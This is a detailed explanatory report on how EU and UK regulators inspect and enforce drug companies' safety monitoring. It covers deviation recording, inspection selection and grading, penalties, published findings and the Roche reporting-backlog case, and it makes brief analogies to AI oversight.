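Under the 2012 rules, a company had to record in its master file any deviation from its own written safety procedures, along with the deviation's impact and how the company was managing it, until it was resolved. Since February 2026, only major or critical deviations have to be recorded there.

The Commission made the change to avoid unnecessary administrative work. Under the old rule, a refresher course finished two days late or a wrong date on a form belonged in the file, and eighty such entries could hide the one about a broken database. Sidley called the change helpful, and Mondaq's *Update to the pharmacovigilance legislative framework* says companies can concentrate on significant failings. The change may also make staff more candid, because they have less reason to keep quiet about a small mistake if it will not appear in a document that inspectors read.

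Inspectors may no longer notice patterns. If five contractors each send one report late every month, each delay looks minor, but sixty in a year suggest that the company is not supervising its contractors. The old rule would have revealed only part of this pattern, because entries stayed in the file only until the company had dealt with them. If each took a month to resolve, an inspector would have found about five on any given day. The company's internal log of deviations would show all sixty, and EMA's draft guidance says the master file should describe how the company records and resolves deviations. An inspector who asks for that log at the start of a visit therefore loses little information under the new rule.

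The grading is a bigger problem, because the company grades its own deviations and has a reason to prefer lower grades if it wants a clean file. The 2025 regulation does not define "major" or "critical", and neither does EMA's question-and-answer document, which deals with signal detection. A company can borrow the audit grades from Module IV, but these leave a lot of room for judgement. If a single serious report arrives a day late, many companies would call the deviation minor, but a strict reader might call it major because it breaks the law and could in theory affect patients.

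The old rule still applies to some companies in the United Kingdom. The MHRA divides UK-licensed medicines into two categories, and the amended EU regulation applies directly only to Category 2. A company that has only Category 1 medicines, and no equivalent EU licences, must still follow the older text and record every deviation. Companies with medicines in both categories should use the amended rules for all of them. The MHRA has said it will consider updating the older text. Until the text is updated, MHRA inspectors may see both kinds of file and could compare them to judge how useful the longer list of deviations is.

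### A late batch of reports

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. A company pays a contractor in Spain to run a helpline for patients who take its blood-pressure medicines. The contractor is supposed to email each suspected side effect to the company's safety department on the same day. On Monday 2 March 2026 it installs new email software, which diverts these messages to a quarantine folder. By Friday 27 March the folder holds 48 reports. On 30 March a company employee does her monthly check of the contractor's call list against the side-effect database and finds that the 48 reports are missing.

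Nine of the reports are serious. The 15-day limit for each one began when the contractor took the call, because the contractor was acting for the company. Staff send all nine to EudraVigilance on 1 April, so the six from calls taken on or before 16 March are late. The oldest, from 2 March, was due on 17 March and is 15 days late. The other 39 reports are non-serious and have a 90-day limit, so the earliest is due on 31 May.

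The company's quality manager grades the deviation as major because two-thirds of the helpline's serious reports were late. If patients in Spain had started to suffer a dangerous new reaction, the company might not have noticed for a month. There is a case for grading the deviation as minor, since the company recovered every report and only six of the 200 serious reports it sent during the period were late. But that 97% punctuality rate is an average across all sources, which obscures how badly the helpline failed.

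On 1 April she adds an entry to the master file. It describes the fault, its dates, its impact (six serious reports up to 15 days late) and what the company is doing about it. The logbook records her name, the date and the reason for the change. She also informs the qualified person, who asks for an audit of the contractor.

Two auditors who have no role in running the helpline visit on 20 and 21 April. The 2024 contract does not mention audits, but the amended regulation requires the contractor to accept them. The auditors find that the contractor changed its software without telling the company or sending a test message, and that nobody there checks whether reports arrive. They grade this as a major finding. They also find that two of the fourteen operators have no signed training record, which they grade as minor.

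The company adds the audit to the list in the annex and puts a note about the major finding in the file. The note summarises the corrective and preventive action plan, with deadlines, and gives the location of the full audit report. Under the plan, the company will check its three other helplines for the same fault by 15 May. The contractor will send a daily count of calls and reports for the company to compare with its database, and a test message after every software change. The two sides will also sign a new contract with the clauses on audits and inspections.

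By 18 May the company has confirmed that all 48 reports are in the database and that no reports from the other helplines are missing. This resolves the deviation, so the quality manager removes the entry. The audit note stays because the company cannot yet show that the new checks work, and an email from the contractor promising to do the daily counts would not be enough. The company removes the note on 31 July, when it has the signed contract, three months of counts that match the database, and a test message that arrived safely after a software update in June.

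An inspector who opens the file in 2027 will find neither the entry nor the note. The list of completed audits will still include the April audit, and the logbook will show that someone added a deviation and later removed it. The inspector can use these records to ask for the audit report and evidence of the repair.

If the quality manager had graded the deviation as minor, the file would have had no entry for it, and the clearest sign of trouble would have been a small dip in the punctuality figures. Even that dip would have disappeared if a clerk had entered 30 March as the date of receipt for all 48 reports.

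## How inspections are conducted and enforced

An inspector could expose that false date by comparing the company's side-effect database with the contractor's list of calls. Article 111 of the 2001 directive lets inspectors from the competent authorities see both, because it covers the premises, records and master file of the company and of any firm that does safety work for it. In the UK, inspectors may enter such premises at any reasonable time, with or without notice, according to the MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*.

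These powers are wide, but few people exercise them. The MHRA carried out 32 inspections in the year to March 2022, so most companies were not inspected that year.

### Which companies get inspected

For medicines with EU-wide licences, EMA and the national authorities run a rolling programme of inspections. Under EMA's *Union procedure on the coordination of EU pharmacovigilance inspections* (2014), a company should in principle have its first inspection within four years of its first EU-wide licence. Later inspections follow a four-year cycle, which the authorities can shorten or lengthen according to risk. The supervisory authority usually fits these inspections into its national programme, alongside those of companies that hold only national licences. The MHRA sets no interval between inspections for a company without critical findings.

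EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014) lists the factors that should give a company higher priority for inspection. Many are recent changes, such as a merger, a new qualified person, a new contractor or a new side-effect database. Records can go missing when a company changes databases, and a new qualified person may not yet know where the weak points are. A company also ranks higher if it has a medicine with large sales, special safety conditions on its licence or few alternatives, because a failure could do more harm. Companies that have never been inspected also get higher priority.

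The authorities may add a random element when they choose which companies to inspect. Without it, a company that knew the selection factors could work out that its next inspection was years away.

The MHRA sometimes asks companies for their master file, UK sales figures and a list of medicines that need extra safety measures to help it decide which companies to inspect. Such a request does not always lead to an inspection.

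### Routine visits and visits with a cause

Inspectors do not need to suspect wrongdoing to carry out a routine inspection. They normally examine the whole monitoring system, using a few medicines as examples of how it works. They can also inspect a single medicine, looking at the general system only as far as it affects that medicine.

A for-cause inspection follows a specific trigger, such as a company sending reports late, announcing a safety problem to the public before telling the authorities, withdrawing a medicine without warning, or failing to carry out an earlier corrective and preventive action plan. The MHRA also acts on tips from whistleblowers and other regulators, and may then give little or no notice. EMA's coordination procedure also lists frequent changes in the master file's location as a possible trigger, which makes it riskier for a company to keep moving the file in search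 of a lenient supervisory authority.

Authorities can also inspect a company before they grant a licence. These pre-authorisation inspections are optional and make most sense when the company is new to the EU, has a poor record, or wants to sell a medicine with unusual safety conditions. If the inspectors find serious weaknesses, the authorities can refuse the licence, attach conditions, demand a second inspection before approval, or approve the medicine and schedule an early inspection. They have to work quickly because the licence application has its own assessment deadlines.

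Inspectors work remotely when travel is difficult or the important staff are elsewhere. They read documents online, interview people by video and examine the database through remote access or a demonstration. If they find something serious, they can follow up in person. In a joint inspection, inspectors from two or more countries visit the same site together. Countries may instead coordinate separate visits, so that one country checks a correction at the company's head office and another checks it at a local subsidiary.

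### Why the MHRA narrowed its inspections

Between 2013/14 and 2017/18, the MHRA completed fewer inspections each year, and each one took longer. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023) attributes this to the growing complexity of companies' monitoring systems. By 2018/19 the total had fallen to 18, according to that year's edition of the report. The more a team examines at one large company, the less time it has to inspect others.

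The agency began changing its approach in 2019 and now schedules routine inspections under four headings, each with its own risk assessment:

- **Routine monitoring:** Can the company detect, assess and report new or changed risks?
- **Routine risk management and safety communication:** Do new warnings reach patients and doctors, for example through the leaflet in the box?
- **Additional risk minimisation:** Does the company carry out the special measures it agreed to, such as a pregnancy prevention programme?
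- **Safety studies:** Do studies that observe patients in ordinary care follow the approved plan and collect the right data? Inspectors often visit the clinics as well.

In 2020/21, the first full year of the new model, the MHRA completed 37 inspections, about twice as many as two years earlier. The agency attributes the increase to the narrower scope. The pandemic probably contributed too, since inspectors did all 37 remotely and spent no time travelling.

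Narrower inspections can miss problems, because a team that spends three days on leaflets may never open the side-effect database. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2020/21 gives the reduced scope as one likely reason why inspectors found fewer major failings per visit, so the drop does not show that companies had improved. Inspectors can cover two headings in one visit, and can widen the scope on the spot if they suspect serious non-compliance.

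The agency piloted separate inspections of contractors that do safety work for drug companies, but concluded that it could not sustain a routine programme. It now examines most of these contractors only when it inspects the companies that hire them, although one weak contractor could cause the same fault at many of its clients.

### Inside an inspection

Suppose that the supervisory authority inspects the company with the Spanish helpline in March 2027, and that a clerk had entered 30 March 2026 as the date of receipt for all 48 delayed reports.

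The company receives a letter some weeks before the inspection. When EMA's committee on medicines for human use requested the inspection, EMA's standard letter includes requests for written confirmation that every site will accept the inspectors and give them direct access to documents, and for a first set of papers, including the current master file. The inspectors use the master file to choose sample medicines, sites and people to interview, then request more papers.

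EU guidance leaves much of the practical detail to national authorities. The MHRA sends one to four inspectors for two to five days. The lead inspector gives the company and the qualified person a draft inspection plan. The company must have everything listed in its master file available, including procedures, minutes of safety meetings, contracts and the risk assessments behind its audit plans. Many companies would struggle to assemble these documents in a few days if they had not kept them in order.

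Interviews rarely have exact start times because, according to the MHRA's *What to expect from GPvP inspections* (2018), inspectors get more done by reading documents and asking questions as they arise. They mainly speak to the people who do the daily work, but the qualified person or a deputy must be available throughout the inspection. Under Module III, inspectors should check whether the qualified person sees performance figures and audit reports and can act on them. In the example, they might ask the qualified person when she heard about the helpline's fault, what she asked for, and whether she got it.

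If MHRA inspectors find serious problems in one part of the business, they may interview a senior executive and ask that person to attend the closing meeting. This can help the qualified person deal with an unresponsive colleague, because a manager who ignored her emails may have to explain the consequences to an inspector in front of his own boss.

Comparing records is often the most revealing part of an inspection. EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Report*, a template for inspectors, includes checks that compare the side-effect database with product complaints, questions to the company's medical information line, and serious events in clinical trials. An inspector who traces a case in the database back to the original call or email may find a wrong date or a description that the company has softened. This won't turn up reports missing from the database, so the inspector also has to start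 with the calls and look for each one there.

Inspectors can only check samples. If 2% of relevant calls never reached the database, a random sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of including at least one of them. A sample of about 150 would raise that to 95%. Inspectors improve their odds by choosing calls where they expect trouble, such as those handled by a new contractor or made in a month when the number of reports suddenly fell.

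The Spanish helpline's reports fell to zero for most of March 2026, so the inspectors ask for its call list. The call dates do not match the receipt dates in the database, and six serious reports that appeared to be on time were late. The inspectors then ask for call lists from the other three helplines and find the same error at two of them, going back a year. The clerk had followed the company's written procedure, which wrongly told staff to enter the day a report reached the safety department.

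MHRA inspectors raise problems as they find them so that staff can clear up misunderstandings. They do not give daily summaries, but at the closing meeting they tell the company what they found and what it has to do next.

### Critical, major and minor findings

The written report grades each finding. EMA's template and the MHRA use almost the same definitions:

| Grade | Effect on patients and public health | Breach of the rules |
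|---|---|---|
| Critical | Harms patients' rights, safety or wellbeing, or poses a potential risk to public health | A serious violation of laws and guidelines |
| Major | Could harm patients' rights, safety or wellbeing, or could pose a risk to public health | A violation of laws and guidelines |
| Minor | Inspectors would not expect it to harm patients | None specified |

A finding is critical or major if it meets either test in its row. Read literally, the definitions would make every breach of the law at least major, including a single report sent one day late. Inspectors therefore have to use judgement, and can group several related failings into one finding. EMA's template also has space for comments that are not findings.

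Inspectors can grade a finding more severely because of a company's history. In one case from 2021/22, the MHRA had already given a company a major finding for not submitting periodic safety reports for two active substances. At the next inspection, reports were missing for four substances, and the inspectors graded the finding critical, partly because the company had not fixed the problem.

Inspectors could grade the wrong receipt dates as major or critical, the top two grades. All the reports did reach EudraVigilance, which supports grading the finding as major. But the error hid late reports for a year, and EMA's figures on the company's punctuality were wrong during that time. Suppose the inspectors decide that this is a serious violation and grade it critical.

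The inspection report covers only what the inspectors saw and heard. EMA warns readers in its template not to infer that anything else was satisfactory, so a report without findings does not show that the company's whole safety system is sound.

### The repair plan and the return visit

The MHRA aims to send its report within 25 working days of the closing meeting or of receiving the last document, whichever is later. The company then has 25 working days to reply. EMA's *Union procedure on the follow-up of pharmacovigilance inspections* (2020) normally gives the company 30 working days to reply and the inspectors 30 to assess the answer. EMA's *Pharmacovigilance inspection procedures* says national authorities should base their own procedures on these EU ones.

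In its reply, the company must identify the root cause of each finding, determine how far the problem extends, and propose a corrective and preventive action plan with deadlines and a tangible deliverable for each step. It may dispute a finding, in which case the inspectors should ask for supporting documents.

In the example, the company would miss the cause if it blamed the clerk in its answer. It needs to rewrite the procedure, retrain staff at every helpline, and correct a year of dates. It also needs to find out whether sales offices and other contractors made the same mistake. Inspectors could then check the revised procedure, the training records and a list of corrected cases.

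The authority can close the inspection once it accepts the company's corrective plan, before the company has carried it out. The company must tell the lead inspector if it can no longer meet a deadline for a critical or major finding, and the inspector may ask for regular progress reports. Otherwise, the main check is the next inspection. Under EMA's procedure, inspectors should consider returning within 12 to 18 months after critical findings, and after 24 to 36 months for significant major ones. Other companies go back into the routine inspection programme. If inspectors later find that the company has broken its commitments without good reason, they can record this as a new finding, possibly a critical one.

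Some problems are too urgent to leave for a year or more with a company that has just failed an inspection. If a company has failed to submit a large number of reports, for example, the inspectors can alert EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. They should tell it how many reports were missing, what share of the total they made up, how serious they were and how many patients took the medicine. The committee can then judge whether the missing evidence changes the medicine's balance of benefits and risks, while the inspectors deal with the faulty system.

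In the UK, every critical finding goes to a compliance team at the MHRA, which can refer the case to a senior panel called Inspection Action Group 2. The panel's most common recommendation has been an early re-inspection. The MHRA reports that most companies had made adequate progress by the time they were re-inspected, though a minority came back to the panel for possible further action.

### Penalties

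Authorities decide case by case, mainly according to the harm a failing could do. Module III sets out the options, which run roughly from mild to severe as follows:

| Measure | What it means for the company |
|---|---|
| Meeting or advice | Officials explain the rules and review the repair plan |
| Closer monitoring | Earlier re-inspection, with findings passed to other regulators |
| Warning letter or infringement notice | A formal statement of the breach, often with steps and deadlines |
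| Publication | The company's name appears on a list of serious or persistent offenders |
| Delay or conditions on new licences | New medicines wait until the company has repaired its system |
| Change to an existing licence | New warnings or limits on who may take the medicine |
| Recall | The company takes back packs, for example those without an important warning |
| Suspension or revocation of the licence | Sales stop, temporarily or for good |
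| Fine | A fixed sum, a share of profits or a daily charge |
| Criminal prosecution | Possible imprisonment, depending on national law |

The order is approximate, since a small fine is less severe than a recall. Authorities can combine measures or skip the early ones in an emergency.

The MHRA rarely uses the measures further down this list. Its website names one company, Omega Pharma, that has received an infringement notice for pharmacovigilance failings, in October 2013. The low number of notices could mean that companies usually repair their systems once inspectors have found a critical fault, as the agency's account of its re-inspections suggests, or that the agency is too patient.

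The sanctions mostly fall on the company. The MHRA's *Actions as a result of referral to the Inspection Action Group ("IAG")* (2025) lists only one pharmacovigilance action aimed at the qualified person, a request for information. It lists stronger actions against individuals under the rules for making and distributing medicines, where the agency can remove a named person from a licence or refer them to their professional body. The pharmacovigilance list also includes referral to the agency's criminal enforcement unit, which could in principle lead to a case against an individual.

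A company can contest the strongest measures. If the MHRA proposes to suspend, change or revoke a licence, the company can object in writing or pay £11,000 for a hearing. The hearing produces an opinion, but the agency still makes the decision. The company has no right of appeal against an immediate suspension, although it can challenge one in the High Court.

### EU fines

For medicines with EU-wide licences, the European Commission can impose its own fines under Regulation 658/2007. EMA opens the investigation, as it did against Roche in 2012 after an MHRA inspection, and the Commission makes the final decision. It can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke its obligations intentionally or through negligence.

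The maximum fine is 5% of the company's EU turnover in the previous business year. If the company does not end the breach, the Commission can add daily payments of up to 2.5% of its average daily EU turnover. For obstructing the investigation, such as by supplying misleading information, the fine is capped at 0.5% of annual turnover and the daily payments at 0.5% of average daily turnover.

The European Commission could fine a company with an EU turnover of €2 billion up to €100 million, followed by up to €137,000 a day until it complied. Obstruction could cost the company another €10 million, plus about €27,000 a day. Medicines with only national licences fall outside the Commission's regime, so fines for them depend on national law. Germany's Medicines Act, for example, caps fines at €25,000.

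The Commission's power to impose fines is based on Regulation 726/2004. The new EU medicines legislation replaces that regulation, but the current ceilings on fines should remain in use until most of the new rules apply in December 2028. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) noted in May that some measures would apply earlier.

### The licence as leverage

A company needs a licence to sell its medicine, so regulators can threaten to suspend the licence, which can be a stronger threat than a fine. Suppose the company with the €2 billion turnover earns €400 million a year from one heart medicine. Suspending that licence would cost it about €1.1 million a day in sales, eight times the largest daily payment the Commission could impose. The losses would begin at once, whereas an investigation that ends in a fine can take years. An authority that oversees products without licensing them, as might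 happen with AI models, could not make this threat unless the law gave it another way to stop sales.

The licence also gives inspectors influence in ordinary disagreements. When an inspector asks for a call list, both sides know that the same authorities decide on the company's licences, so most companies have good reason to hand over the list promptly, even if nobody mentions suspension.

Suspending a medicine's licence may hurt patients more than the company. A company that submits safety reports late is monitoring its medicine badly, but the medicine may still be safe. A suspension would then harm patients to prevent a harm that might never occur. If 40,000 people take the company's epilepsy drug, a sudden suspension would force them to switch, and some would have seizures. Other manufacturers might not be able to make enough of a substitute.

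Regulators have faced this choice after other kinds of inspection. In January 2015, EMA recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines because a French inspection had cast doubt on studies by the Indian research firm GVK Biosciences. The agency allowed national authorities to postpone suspending a medicine if it was critically important and the alternatives could not meet patients' needs.

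The threat is therefore most credible against a company whose product is easy to replace, such as one of eight makers of the same blood-pressure tablet. It is weakest against the only maker of an essential drug, which may know that the authorities cannot stop its sales without harming patients. This also supports Module III's advice to give priority to medicines with few alternatives, because inspectors who visit early may find a fault while a repair plan is still enough.

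Regulators can act more freely on medicines that are not yet on sale. If they delay a new licence until the company repairs its monitoring system, no patient loses a current treatment, though patients who could benefit from the new one have to wait. The company loses expected sales and may fall behind a competitor. This gives regulators strong leverage over a company with several new medicines under review, but very little over one that sells only old ones.

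## What inspections have found

Inspectors almost always find something wrong, but rarely anything bad enough to put a licence at risk. The MHRA recorded at least two findings at each of its 32 inspections in the year to March 2022, and graded six of the 169 findings critical. Such figures help show which parts of a monitoring system tend to fail. They don't reliably show whether companies are improving, because the totals also depend on which companies inspectors visit, what they examine and how they write up the results.

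### EU inspections in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, national inspectors carried out 59 inspections of companies with EU-wide licences for human medicines, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025). Of these, 52 were at the site of the company's qualified person or master file, six were at contractors, licensing partners or affiliates, and one was at a global safety centre.

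EMA published findings only for the ten inspections that its committee on medicines for human use had requested. Those ten produced 87 findings, of which 29 were major, 58 minor and none critical. The most common subjects were the handling of side-effect reports, quality systems and master files. Side-effect reports accounted for 22 findings, 12 of them major. Some companies had weaknesses in submitting and following up reports, and others in searching medical journals. Two of the major findings concerned the duty, dating from the 1993 directive, to bring reports from all sources together at a single point in the EU.

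The lack of critical findings offers limited reassurance. In the UK, six of the 32 inspections in 2021/22 led to a critical finding. At the same rate, ten EU inspections would produce no critical findings about one time in eight ((26/32)^10 ≈ 0.125). EMA also gave no results for the other 49 inspections.

EMA's *Inspections and compliance*, part of its summary of 2025, gives even less detail. It reports ten pharmacovigilance inspections requested by EMA's human and veterinary committees but does not list findings. The number fell from 2024, which EMA attributes to the three-year cycle of its inspection programme. More than 90% of pharmacovigilance inspections in the EU take place under national programmes, so the EMA figures cover only a small share of them.

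### Findings in the UK

The MHRA has published much more. The table gives its results for four years, with averages calculated from the totals. For 2014/15, the numbers of inspections and critical findings come from the agency's summary, MHRA (2015), and the other totals come from *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published*, an item on the trade news site GMP Compliance.

| Year (April to March) | Inspections | Critical | Major | Minor | All findings per inspection | Critical findings per inspection |
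|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 56 | 19 | 192 | 172 | 6.8 | 0.34 |
| 2014/15 | 48 | 27 | 169 | 155 | 7.3 | 0.56 |
| 2017/18 | 22 | 4 | 89 | 69 | 7.4 | 0.18 |
| 2021/22 | 32 | 6 | 72 | 91 | 5.3 | 0.19 |

The latest annual report listed on the MHRA's page *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present* covers 2021/22. The consultancy QbD Group, in *A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics*, cites an MHRA figure of 17 inspections for 2022/23 and says that most of that year's critical findings came from routine first inspections.

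Between 2014/15 and 2021/22, the average number of findings per inspection fell by 28%, and the average number of critical findings fell by two-thirds. The starting year was unusually bad, which exaggerates the drop, but critical findings do seem to have become rarer. The MHRA counted 94 in the ten years to March 2022, 64 of them in the first three years. In the remaining seven years, the average was at most 0.17 critical findings per inspection. The agency nevertheless describes the average as stable.

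### Why the trend is hard to interpret

One possible explanation is that companies improved. EU pharmacovigilance law changed substantially in July 2012, and companies needed time to adapt. The MHRA reported that findings about quality systems rose by 66% per inspection in 2013/14, and that the new master file also led to more findings. A year later, major findings about master files had fallen by about 45%, while inspections had fallen by only 14%. Companies had probably learned how to write the file. But the file is one narrow requirement, and writing a good one is easier than running a good monitoring system.

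Inspectors choose companies by risk, so the companies they visit are not a representative sample. The share of inspections with a specific trigger also varies widely. In the MHRA's figures, it was 19 of 35 in 2015/16, 9 of 37 the following year, and 14 of 32 in 2021/22.

For-cause inspections produce a different pattern of findings from routine ones. In 2021/22, the 14 for-cause inspections averaged 4.0 findings each, against 6.3 for the 18 routine ones, but the for-cause inspections produced four of the six critical findings. A year with more for-cause inspections could therefore have fewer findings overall but more critical ones, even if no company had changed its behaviour.

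Since 2020/21, the MHRA has also inspected companies under four narrower headings, and the results depend heavily on the heading:

| Subject of the inspection, 2021/22 | Inspections | Findings | Findings per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety studies | 4 | 36 | 9.0 |
| Routine monitoring | 17 | 89 | 5.2 |
| Additional risk minimisation | 5 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Routine risk management and safety communication | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |

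If the MHRA replaced some of its inspections of safety studies with inspections of leaflets, the average number of findings would probably fall even if the companies did not change. The reverse seems to have happened in 2021/22, when the average rose from 3.8 to 5.3. The MHRA links that year's increase in risk management findings to more inspections of safety studies and additional risk minimisation, areas in which companies had less experience.

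Critical findings were already less common in 2017/18. Narrower inspections cannot explain this, because the MHRA had not yet adopted the new approach and each inspection took longer than in earlier years. Major findings rose from 3.5 per inspection in 2014/15 to 4.0 in 2017/18. Companies may have fixed their worst faults but continued to have less serious ones. Inspectors may also have become less willing to grade a failing as critical.

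The number of findings also depends on how inspectors group failings. In 2017/18 they gave one company a single critical finding for widespread failures in risk minimisation, periodic safety reports, individual side-effect reports and product information. Another inspector could have recorded these as four findings, so a company with fewer findings may have a worse monitoring system than a company with more.

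Regulators could produce a more useful trend by choosing some companies at random each year, inspecting the same topics at each, and publishing those results separately. A few dozen inspections a year would still give only a rough estimate, but changes in risk priorities would no longer distort it.

### Failings that companies had missed

Descriptions of individual findings are more informative than the totals. In 2021/22, inspectors visited clinics taking part in four safety studies that followed patients in ordinary care. Staff at one clinic had not been using a data collection tool that the study plan required. The company had poor oversight of the tool's use at all its UK sites. Inspectors also found results in the clinic's records that nobody had entered in the study database.

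By then, the company had sent an interim report to EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee without clearly explaining how the tool had been used or what was missing. The decision to stop the study was based on that report. The report looked complete, and regulators could not have learned from it that its data were incomplete.

In another study, inspectors compared patients' medical records with the study database and found that several serious adverse events were missing. The company had already submitted the final study report to the authorities. It had visited the clinics to start and close the study, but made no monitoring visits in between, and its training had not clearly explained to clinic staff where to look in the records. In both cases inspectors found the problem by going to the place where the information originated, and they would have missed it if they had inspected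 only the head office.

Companies also lose track of safety concerns when they change contractors. One company inspected in 2017/18 had not looked for signals for a large proportion of the medicines it sold in the UK. Its previous contractor had identified some possible signals, but nobody had evaluated them after the work moved elsewhere. The company had also kept no records of that contractor's safety monitoring. A new contractor could therefore have fulfilled its contract and still not known about an old concern.

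### Failings that companies knew about

Other companies knew that something was wrong and did not fix it. According to the MHRA, the company with the widespread failures in 2017/18 knew about several of them before inspectors arrived. Another company had problems with an electronic system meant to limit the risks of certain medicines, and it gave the MHRA inaccurate reports on how well the measures worked. When it learned of the problems, it did not investigate them properly or disclose them fully. In 2014/15, about one in 27 critical findings concerned false or misleading information.

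Some companies did not fix faults that inspectors had already pointed out. One had received a critical finding for packing old patient leaflets long after the deadline for replacing them. When inspectors returned in 2021/22, it was still doing so, and its website also carried an old leaflet. Patients were missing current safety information, and inspectors graded the finding critical again.

The company described earlier that failed to submit periodic safety reports was another case from that year. In 2021/22, the MHRA made five return visits because of earlier critical findings, and two of them ended in another critical finding. Five visits are too few to give a reliable rate of repeat failure, but the two repeat findings show why an authority should check that a company has fixed a problem instead of relying on its promise to do so.

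Repeat failures were already a problem in 2013/14, when two companies received critical findings for not fixing how they collected safety information from patient support programmes, which help patients get or use their medicines. The MHRA reported that companies were failing to resolve earlier findings or carry out agreed corrective and preventive action plans more often than in previous years.

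Companies may be tempted to leave a fault unresolved because fixing it can require money for a new database, staff from another department or cooperation from a foreign office, and the benefit to patients may be hard to see. A return visit gives managers a deadline and makes doing nothing riskier, but it does not guarantee that they will act, as the old leaflets show.

### Failings involving the qualified person and the master file

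Having a qualified person does not ensure that anyone is overseeing the system. In 2013/14, one of the 19 critical findings and about 4% of the 192 major findings concerned the qualified person's role and responsibilities.

In a case from 2017/18, a company had agreed to special measures to reduce the risks of some medicines but had not put all of them in place. It had also ignored a national authority's request to monitor specific data in place of a safety study, and had not analysed whether its risk measures worked. The MHRA found that the qualified person was not adequately overseeing or monitoring these commitments.

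That finding alone does not show that the qualified person was careless. They might have asked for information and been refused, or the company might have given them too many other tasks. To decide whether the person or the company was more at fault, an inspector would need to see the person's requests and managers' replies.

Master files were often unreliable as well. In 2017/18, inspectors at 19 of 22 inspections recorded findings about the information companies give to authorities, most commonly about the master file. Some files had inaccurate or missing information. At the company with widespread failures, the file left out parts of the monitoring system, which made the inspection harder to plan and carry out. If a company leaves a contractor out of its file, inspectors may not know to ask about the contractor.

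### How the Roche case began

The Swiss company Roche had both a qualified person and a documented monitoring system when inspectors found one of the largest known backlogs of unassessed safety reports. The MHRA carried out a routine inspection at Roche's UK headquarters in January 2012 and returned at the end of February. Roche's qualified person had held the post since June 2011. EU law did not yet require a master file but required a written description of the monitoring system. The most detailed public account is Carr (2014), the High Court judgment in *Roche Registration Ltd, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State*, a case Roche later brought over a second inspection.

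Much of the problem came from a US programme called Access Solutions. Genentech, part of the Roche group, used it to help doctors and patients with insurance and funding for its medicines. Several contractors, including McKesson, worked on the programme. The MHRA concluded that Genentech and McKesson had received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on.

At the time of the inspection, Roche identified about 80,000 reports from the programme that it had not assessed to determine whether they should be reported to the EU authorities. According to EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* (2012), these included 15,161 reports of patients' deaths. Inspectors also found problems with how Roche evaluated and reported about 23,000 suspected reactions from its other reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

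The medicines may not have caused the deaths. The programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it managed insurance payments and deliveries of medicines. Roche's products included widely used cancer drugs such as Avastin and Herceptin, so many patients probably died of their disease. But no one had assessed whether a medicine might have contributed to the reported deaths. EMA also did not know how many cases had already reached the authorities by another route, such as a report from the patient's doctor.

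The size of the backlog is uncertain. EMA noted in June 2012 that Roche had since given it a lower number, which the authorities had yet to verify. A Roche spokesman later put the revised figure at around 23,000, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. That matches EMA's number for reports from Roche's other systems, so the spokesman may have meant a different group of reports. By either figure, tens of thousands of reports had not gone through the proper process.

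### Why the backlog went unnoticed

Access Solutions dealt with insurance and payment and, like the nurses' home visits in the earlier example, was not set up to collect safety reports. US contractors did much of the work, far from the European safety department. Their staff might record a death to stop a delivery, without considering whether the medicine had caused it. Unless somebody recognised the programme as a source of safety reports, a written description of the monitoring system could omit it and still appear complete.

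EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche* explains that the agency treats information from the later legal procedure as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Roche's description mentioned Access Solutions, or what the company's qualified person knew about the programme before the inspection. He had been in the post for only about seven months when the inspectors first arrived, and much of the backlog may have been older. It would be unfair to conclude from the public record that he neglected his duties.

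The case shows that a named person and a written description are not enough. Inspectors could ask about programmes that the company did not consider part of safety monitoring, and they had the authority to insist on an answer. An AI developer could similarly overlook safety reports if some customers reported dangerous model behaviour through a billing complaints channel run by a contractor.

### The repair and the second inspection

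EMA told Roche to submit a revised plan by 27 June 2012, covering the evaluation of every report from the programme and changes to prevent the problem from recurring. It also required the company to send all known reportable cases to the authorities immediately.

In mid-2013, Roche wrote to EMA about another 1.2 million records from Access Solutions, which the first search had missed and Genentech had since discovered. These were source documents that might contain safety information, so they should not be counted as 1.2 million side effects. The discovery came more than a year after the first inspection, and the MHRA decided to bring its return visit forward.

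Inspectors returned to Roche in the UK in October and November 2013, and visited Genentech in the United States in November. They recorded two critical, two major and at least two minor findings. The MHRA told EMA that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in carrying out its agreed corrective and preventive actions.

Roche then challenged the second inspection in court. It argued, among other things, that the MHRA had not made it clear enough that it was gathering information for proceedings that could end in a large fine. Roche said that if it had understood this, it could have taken legal advice and considered using its right to silence. Notes from the opening meetings show that the inspectors mentioned the proceedings, but Roche's staff said they believed the inspection was a normal follow-up.

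In December 2015, the Court of Appeal ruled that the MHRA had acted lawfully when it inspected Roche and passed the information to EMA, according to Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator's Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015). Roche's qualified person had told the High Court that companies often accept inspectors' findings without question, even when they doubt the legal basis, because they want a good working relationship. If companies expect their answers to support a fine, they may involve lawyers earlier and volunteer less. Regulators need to be able to punish serious failings, but they also need staff to be willing to tell inspectors about problems.

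### Five years without a fine

In June 2012, the European Commission asked EMA to begin formal infringement proceedings, and EMA did so on 23 October, covering Roche's 19 medicines with EU-wide licences. This was the first case under Regulation 658/2007, under which the Commission can impose fines. The MHRA had decided in July not to refer its own findings to its enforcement group for a possible criminal investigation.

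EMA sent its report to the Commission in April 2014. The Commission returned the file in July 2015 for further work on certain facts, and EMA submitted an updated report in July 2016. The Commission closed the case without a penalty on 15 December 2017, more than five years after the proceedings began and almost six years after the first inspection.

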